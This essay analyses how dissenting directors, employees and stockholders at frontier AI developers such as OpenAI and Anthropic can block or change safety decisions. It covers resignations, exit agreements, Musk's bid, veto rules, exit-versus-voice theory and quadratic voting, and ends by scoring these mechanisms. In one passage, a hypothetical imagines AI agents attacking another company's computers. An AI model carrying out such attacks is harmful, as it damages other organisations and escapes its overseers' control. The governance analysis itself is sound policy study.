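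Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI had promised their team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that OpenAI had more to do and was committed to doing it. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning.

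OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups, so the resignations did not protect the work the two men had led. But on 28 May, 11 days after Leike published his criticism, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. That September the board reorganised the committee without Altman as a member and gave it the power to delay releases. The committee has since formally requested two delays.

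The resignations probably put pressure on the board to create the committee, but they were not the only reason. OpenAI had recently begun training a new frontier model and was in trouble over its treatment of departing employees. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for more powerful AI, left that October. OpenAI disbanded his team too, but made no comparable change in policy afterward.

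### OpenAI's exit agreements

Some people who left OpenAI could not safely say why. In May 2024, Vox revealed that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep the promise itself secret. Those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the private sales where they might turn their shares into cash.

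Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, resigned that April and refused to sign. He valued his shares at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned.

The public criticism led OpenAI to withdraw the threat within days. Altman said he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained the provisions. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

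This is the clearest case of departing employees changing a policy at the company they left. The policy covered what they could say, and changing it did not alter any rule about training or releasing models. The main value for safety was that other people could now speak. Kokotajlo and others signed the "Right to Warn" letter that June.

### Musk's $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025, Elon Musk tried to buy control of OpenAI, which he was also suing. He led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. He said he wanted OpenAI to return to open and safety-focused work, but he also owned a rival, xAI, so OpenAI's directors had good reason to doubt his motives.

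The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later. Musk could not bypass the directors, because a nonprofit has no stockholders who can sell to a bidder. The attorneys general could have examined a sale but could not have forced the board to accept his offer.

Musk's bid complicated OpenAI's planned restructuring, which would have ended the nonprofit's control, because it suggested a high minimum price for giving up that control. Musk told the court he would withdraw the bid if OpenAI left the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 the nonprofit kept its power to appoint directors and received a stake worth about $130 billion.

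Musk's bid may have helped the nonprofit get better terms, but so may the attorneys general's review, which began before the bid, and the considerable rise in OpenAI's value during 2025. The bid did not change OpenAI's safety framework or delay a model.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon gave up his shares when he left Anthropic in September 2026. He had worked there for four months, and employees receive no shares until they have stayed for six, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. His would have vested in about November, the month Anthropic listed on Nasdaq.

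This makes his warning more credible, because he no longer gained from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a competitor, but he criticised that company just as harshly. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he was worried that it would start to do so under pressure.

Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon wanted AI companies to coordinate, and perhaps to stop improving their models' capabilities for a while. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he resigned days before Amodei called for a slower pace and promised to admit independent evaluators. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views, which may have made that announcement more urgent. But in July over 1,100 people had signed an appeal for a slower pace, and a plan for evaluators probably took longer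 than a few days to prepare. Anthropic did not announce the pause Coxon had suggested.

According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger kept his job, so he can still test Anthropic's safety methods and argue with the people who decide on releases.

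## How the mechanisms compare for a minority that wants a change

To block an action, people who stay at a company to oppose a safety decision need one right that nobody can override, but they usually need a majority of the decision-makers to start a new one.

### Blocking and changing

A veto over policy changes protects whatever policy the company already has. In the running example, a company is worth $100 billion, and holders of 30% of the votes disagree with the other 70% about whether outsiders should review every model before release. The review would cost the company $2 billion. Suppose the 30% can veto any change to the review policy.

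| Existing policy | What the 30% want | What their veto achieves |
|---|---|---|
| No review | To introduce review | Nothing |
| Review | To keep review | Review stays |
| Review | To abolish review | Nothing |
| No review | To keep review out | Review stays out |

Cautious dissenters should therefore get the safeguard adopted before they ask for a veto. If they ask too early, the same veto may let opponents block the safeguard.

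A veto over releases is more useful to cautious dissenters, who can refuse consent to any model that outsiders have not reviewed. Suppose a release is worth $5 billion to the company. Blocking it would cost the majority $3.5 billion, while accepting review would cost the majority only $1.4 billion. The majority therefore does better by accepting review, provided it believes the dissenters would block the release, which would cost them $1.5 billion. A veto holder with no interest in safety could make the same threat and ask for cash.

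This veto is of very little use to dissenters who want faster releases. They could block one model's release to press the majority to drop review of the next, but that would delay a release they want.

### How many people should have to agree

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock studied how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they add together two costs that a member can expect from any voting rule.

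External costs are the harm that other people's decisions do to the member. They fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because the member can then refuse anything harmful. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise as more people have to agree, because it becomes harder to replace a supporter who demands too much. When a proposal needs everyone's support, each person can hold out for most of the benefit.

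The best rule is the one with the lowest total. These invented figures are for a board of seven that wants to amend its safety framework:

| Votes required | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 1 | 37 |
| 2 | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| 3 | 16 | 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 6 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| 7 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The board should require five votes here, but other decisions need other rules. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could badly damage them, as when a town needs near-consensus among neighbours before it rezones a piece of land. *The Costs of Decision-Making* points out that a single decider would be the most efficient rule if only the time and effort of deciding mattered. An emergency comes close to this. If AI agents are attacking another company's computers, an unnecessary one-hour halt does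 little harm, while waiting for four directors could do a lot. Loosening a safety framework is more like rezoning, since the damage may be severe and last for years.

The theory fits a frontier developer badly in one important respect, because it covers only external costs that fall on members of the group. Requiring unanimity protects each director from the others, but it doesn't protect outsiders if all seven directors agree to release a model that helps criminals attack a hospital.

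Buchanan and Tullock also assume that people choose a rule before they know who will be in control. They note that someone who expects to be the dictator expects no external costs from dictatorship. When Anthropic's founders created the Class F share, they knew who would hold it, so they had less reason than other stockholders to worry about the people who would be outvoted.

A company could also require more votes to loosen a safety rule than to tighten it, such as five rather than four. This openly favours caution, which makes sense if a mistaken release is usually worse than a mistaken delay. Dissenters who want more speed tend to dispute that assumption.

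### Owners who want different things

When voters have different interests, they spend more effort arguing and building coalitions, and they may make worse decisions. Hansmann (2006), in *Ownership and Organizational Form*, treats these as separate problems. One reason for the worse decisions is that a majority vote tends to follow the median owner's preference rather than the average preference. Suppose five equal owners want to delay a model by 0, 0, 0, 6 and 9 months. The average is three months, but the median owner wants no delay, so the company releases the model at once.

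Hansmann finds that large companies nearly always avoid this problem by giving votes to people with similar stakes. Farmers' marketing cooperatives usually handle a single crop, although handling several would spread their risks. Some leading law firms once divided profits by age, apparently to avoid quarrels about who deserved more. Two or three partners with very different interests can cope because they can negotiate. The evidence is mostly from patterns of ownership, and Hansmann concedes that nobody has established whether the arguments or the bad decisions do more damage.

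Anthropic follows this pattern in giving its business partners mostly non-voting shares, which keeps companies that also sell computing power out of stockholder votes. But it departs from the pattern by dividing the remaining power among founders, employees, public investors and trustees, who have good reasons to disagree. The founders' majority makes those disagreements easier to settle because most of the other participants cannot affect the result. In Buchanan and Tullock's terms, this lowers Anthropic's decision costs but raises the external costs for everyone the founders outvote.

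### Who leaves first

Albert Hirschman warned that when exit is easy, the most concerned people leave first, and OpenAI's early losses fit this pattern well. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei and six colleagues left over disagreements about AI safety. Daniela Amodei had been OpenAI's vice president of safety and policy. Jan Leike, who resigned later, now leads Anthropic's alignment science, its research on keeping models under human control. In November 2023, the month OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Dario Amodei rejected a proposal to merge the two companies. A merger might have brought back some of OpenAI's strongest internal critics.

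Other cases fit less well. Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning but stayed at Anthropic. Employees with a lot of unvested stock also forfeit it by leaving, so the first to go may be the newest or the richest rather than the most worried. Exit does not always weaken voice, since OpenAI's staff won in 2023 by threatening to leave together.

Hirschman later revised his view of voice. He had treated protest as a cost that people try to minimise, but in an essay also titled *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he wrote that the protests after the American invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings had reminded him that people sometimes find protest fulfilling in itself. This may help explain why employees sign letters that seem unlikely to work, but their satisfaction gives the company no reason to agree.

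### Why voting can beat selling

*Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) compares the two strategies for investors who dislike what a company does to other people. In the paper's model, each company either stays dirty and does harm *h* to people around the world, or pays *d* to become clean. Society gains from the change whenever *h* exceeds *d*.

Each investor puts a weight *λ* (lambda) on other people's welfare. Someone with *λ* = 0.01 would give up one cent to gain others a dollar. An investor who owns a fraction *s* of the company votes for it to become clean if:

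*λ*[*h* − (1 − *s*)*d*] > *sd*

The left-hand side is the net gain to everyone else, multiplied by how much the investor cares about them, and the right-hand side is the investor's own loss. As *s* becomes tiny, that loss nearly disappears, so anyone who cares even slightly about others votes for the company to become clean exactly when *h* exceeds *d*. If most votes belong to such people, the result is the best one for society. Outvoted investors also bear their share of the cost, so nobody can leave others to pay.

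Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 chose to release a toxic chemical into the Ohio River rather than burn it. Burning it would have cost $19 million and prevented an estimated $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of the company, so their share of the cost would have been $3.8 million, and they would have voted for burning only if their *λ* was above about 0.01. An investor with a typical diversified portfolio of $500,000 would have lost 19 cents. The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

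Selling works through the share price. If some investors refuse to own dirty companies, those companies' shares fall, and managers who want a high price have a reason to clean up. But investors who do not care buy the cheaper shares, which limits the fall. If a fraction *μ* of investors refuse and cleaning up costs *d* per company, market values fall by only *μd*. With 30% refusing and a clean-up cost of $2 billion, each company's value falls by $600 million, and fewer than 30% of companies become clean.

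Sellers also give up the more profitable shares, so only the most concerned investors are willing to sell. If every company faced DuPont's costs, nobody would sell unless some investors had a *λ* of at least 0.04. Even those investors might announce a sale, wait for companies to clean up and then quietly buy shares in those still dirty. Selling can also push companies to clean up when doing so costs more than the harm it prevents.

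If most investors care only about money, however, selling does at least as well as voting, though neither is likely to produce the best result. A campaign to sell or boycott also makes news each time a well-known person joins it, whereas a vote makes news twice at most. As the campaign grows, it pressures even people who care only about themselves. Broccardo and colleagues therefore think a highly motivated minority may achieve more by selling or boycotting than by voting. They add that such a campaign can succeed whether or not its goal is good for society.

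Employees are in a stronger position than investors who sell, because a company can't easily replace highly qualified workers. In an earlier version of the model, an employer that dominates a labour market cleans up before anyone has to leave if enough workers refuse to work for a dirty company, so they lose nothing by refusing. OpenAI's staff got Altman back in a similar way. This could also work for a safety policy if enough of them cared about it as much.

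### When founders have the majority or investors disagree

The result for voting assumes that the vote binds the company, which it usually doesn't in Delaware. Even a binding vote could fail at a frontier developer in two other ways.

If founders hold most of the votes, only their concern for others affects the result. At Anthropic, four founders could decide such a vote. Suppose outside review costs the example company $2 billion and prevents $10 billion of expected harm to outsiders. Founders with 10% of the shares and a majority of the votes would lose $200 million, while everyone else combined would gain a net $8.2 billion. Founders who consider only these effects would support review if their *λ* was above about 0.024. That threshold is low, but if the founders don't meet it, small investors can't change the result, however many there are and however much they care about others.

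Founder control helps if the founders care more than other investors. It also protects a careful company from a selfish bidder who would buy it cheaply and drop the safeguards. Broccardo and colleagues explain that small stockholders might accept such a bid even if they disliked its consequences, because one person's refusal hardly affects the outcome and the bidder can threaten to pay less to anyone who holds out. Poison pills already make these bids difficult in the United States, so the extra protection from founder control may be small.

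Disagreement about the danger is a more serious problem. The model assumes that everybody knows *h*, but nobody knows how much harm a new AI model will do. Suppose every stockholder is generous. Those with 45% of the votes think review would prevent $10 billion of harm, and those with 55% think it would prevent $1 billion. The vote fails, although the average estimate, weighted by votes, is $5.05 billion, more than twice the cost. With the percentages reversed, the vote would pass even if review would actually prevent only $1 billion of harm.

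Both sides in this example already care about other people but need better evidence, most of which the company's managers hold. The managers may not present it fairly, since their jobs and shares depend on the decision. Broccardo and colleagues say it is not obvious whether poor information hurts voting or selling more. At an AI developer it probably hurts both a great deal, so an outside evaluator with good access could change more votes than an appeal to investors' consciences.

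### Counting how much people care

Quadratic voting is meant to measure how strongly people feel. *Quadratic voting and the public good* credits the idea to the economist Glen Weyl, building on work from the 1970s and 1980s. People buy votes, and the total price is proportional to the square of the number they buy. If one vote costs $10,000, two cost $40,000 and three cost $90,000.

Suppose 100 stockholders each own 1% of the example company, and 30 of them want outside review. Review would cost each stockholder $20 million, but the 30 supporters value it enough that each would still be $60 million better off. Everyone thinks one extra vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the result, so an extra vote is worth $60,000 to a supporter and $20,000 to an opponent.

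A third vote is worth an extra $50,000 to a supporter, but a fourth is not worth another $70,000. An opponent pays $10,000 for one vote but won't pay $30,000 more for a second.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stockholders | 30 | 70 |
| Gain or loss for each if review passes | $60 million gain | $20 million loss |
| Votes each buys | 3 | 1 |
| Payment by each | $90,000 | $10,000 |
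| Total votes | 90 | 70 |

The proposal for review passes, although it would have lost an ordinary vote by 70 to 30. Supporters gain $1.8 billion in total and opponents lose $1.4 billion, so stockholders as a group are $400 million better off. If each supporter gained only $25 million, they would buy one vote each and lose, which would be the better result for stockholders as a group. The method works the same way for a minority that wants to abolish an existing review.

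In *Quadratic voting as efficient corporate governance*, Posner and Weyl recommend quadratic voting for corporations because majority and supermajority rules let large stockholders exploit small ones. Their *Voting Squared* makes a similar case for politics and argues that supermajority rules and cumulative voting cause problems such as gridlock. Their *Quadratic Vote Buying, Square Root Voting, and Corporate Governance* (2013) describes a version without payments, in which a stockholder's votes equal the square root of their shares. One investor with 10,000 shares would get 100 votes, while 10,000 investors with one share each would get 10,000 votes in total.

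Wealth distorts the result because the number of votes people buy depends partly on how rich they are. An employee might hesitate to spend $90,000 on three votes, but a billionaire founder could buy 30 for $9 million and hardly notice.

Voters can also collude. A stockholder who buys ten votes pays $1 million, but ten friends who buy one vote each pay $100,000 in total. In the example, the 70 opponents could win by 140 votes to 90 if each agreed to buy two votes for $40,000. Under the square-root version, a large investor could gain votes by dividing its shares among many accounts.

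Posner and Weyl claim that quadratic voting is efficient only under "reasonable conditions". *Voting Squared* (2015) discloses that they had co-founded a start-up to sell the system. Another limitation for safety decisions is that people outside the company get no votes, however much they might lose.

### Scoring the mechanisms

These scores are rough judgements. "Block" means stopping a release or a policy change, and "change" means getting a different policy adopted. The scores assume the dissenters can use the mechanism.

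| Mechanism | Speed | Cost to the dissenter | Power to block | Power to change | Protection of outsiders | Openness to abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety committee that can halt releases | Days | Low | High, for caution only | Medium | High if well informed | Medium |
| Appointment of directors | Months | Low | Low | High | Medium | Medium |
| Dismissal of the chief executive | Days | High | Medium | Medium | Uncertain | High |
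| Advisory stockholder vote | Up to a year | Low | None | Low | Low | Low |
| Cumulative voting for directors | A year or more | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Veto over policy changes | Immediate | Low | High | None | Depends on the existing policy | High |
| Quadratic voting | Weeks | Depends on votes bought | Medium | Medium | Low | High |
| Internal objection or letter | Days | Medium | Low | Low | Low | Low |
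| Collective refusal to work | Days | High | Medium | Medium | Depends on the employees' aim | Medium |
| Report to a regulator | Weeks or months | Medium | Depends on the regulator | Low | Medium | Low |
| Stockholder lawsuit | Years | High | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Action by an attorney general | Months or years | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Resignation | Immediate | High | None | Low | Low | Low |
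| Sale of shares | Immediate if listed | Low | None | None | None | Low |
| Buyout of the dissenters | Months | Low if the price is fair | None | None | None | High |
| Payment to the majority for a safer policy | Weeks or months | Very high | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

No single mechanism is fast, places little burden on dissenters and has strong power to change policy. The two delays the OpenAI committee requested show that a quick block is possible, but someone still has to decide what happens afterwards. Dissenters can get further by combining mechanisms.

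### A temporary halt, then an independent decision

A company could let any one of a few named people, such as a director, a trustee or the head of model testing, stop a release for 14 days. A panel whose members own no shares would then decide whether to extend the halt. If the panel reached no decision in time, the company could go ahead with the release.

If the $2 billion delay in the example lasts 90 days and its cost builds up evenly, a 14-day halt costs about $311 million. If a dangerous release would do $10 billion of harm, the halt is worth its cost when it has more than about a 3.1% chance of preventing that harm. Each person could have only one halt a year, to discourage using halts as a bargaining tool. Dissenters who wanted to move faster could have a right to appeal a long delay to the same panel.

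Directors and stockholders would lose the final decision on some releases to a panel whose members bear none of the financial cost. The company's charter or a contract would have to give the panel its authority. The 14-day deadline would also create a risk, because testers might need a month to understand a new capability, and executives could wait for the deadline to pass.

### A higher threshold that expires

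A company could instead make new safeguards hard to remove for a limited time. Four of seven directors could adopt a safeguard, but removing it in the first three years would take five votes. After that, four would be enough. A single director who changed sides under commercial pressure could no longer undo a recent safeguard, but a majority that still objected after three years could remove it.

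The length of the lock matters. Anthropic published its pledge to pause in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026. A two-year lock would have expired by then, but a three-year lock would still have applied.

This arrangement is less flexible. Directors might have to keep a test that no longer detects anything useful, and a company might make vaguer promises if it knew it could not easily withdraw them. The arrangement also doesn't help a minority whose safeguard the board has never adopted. In the example, the 30% would still have to persuade four directors before the lock could protect them.
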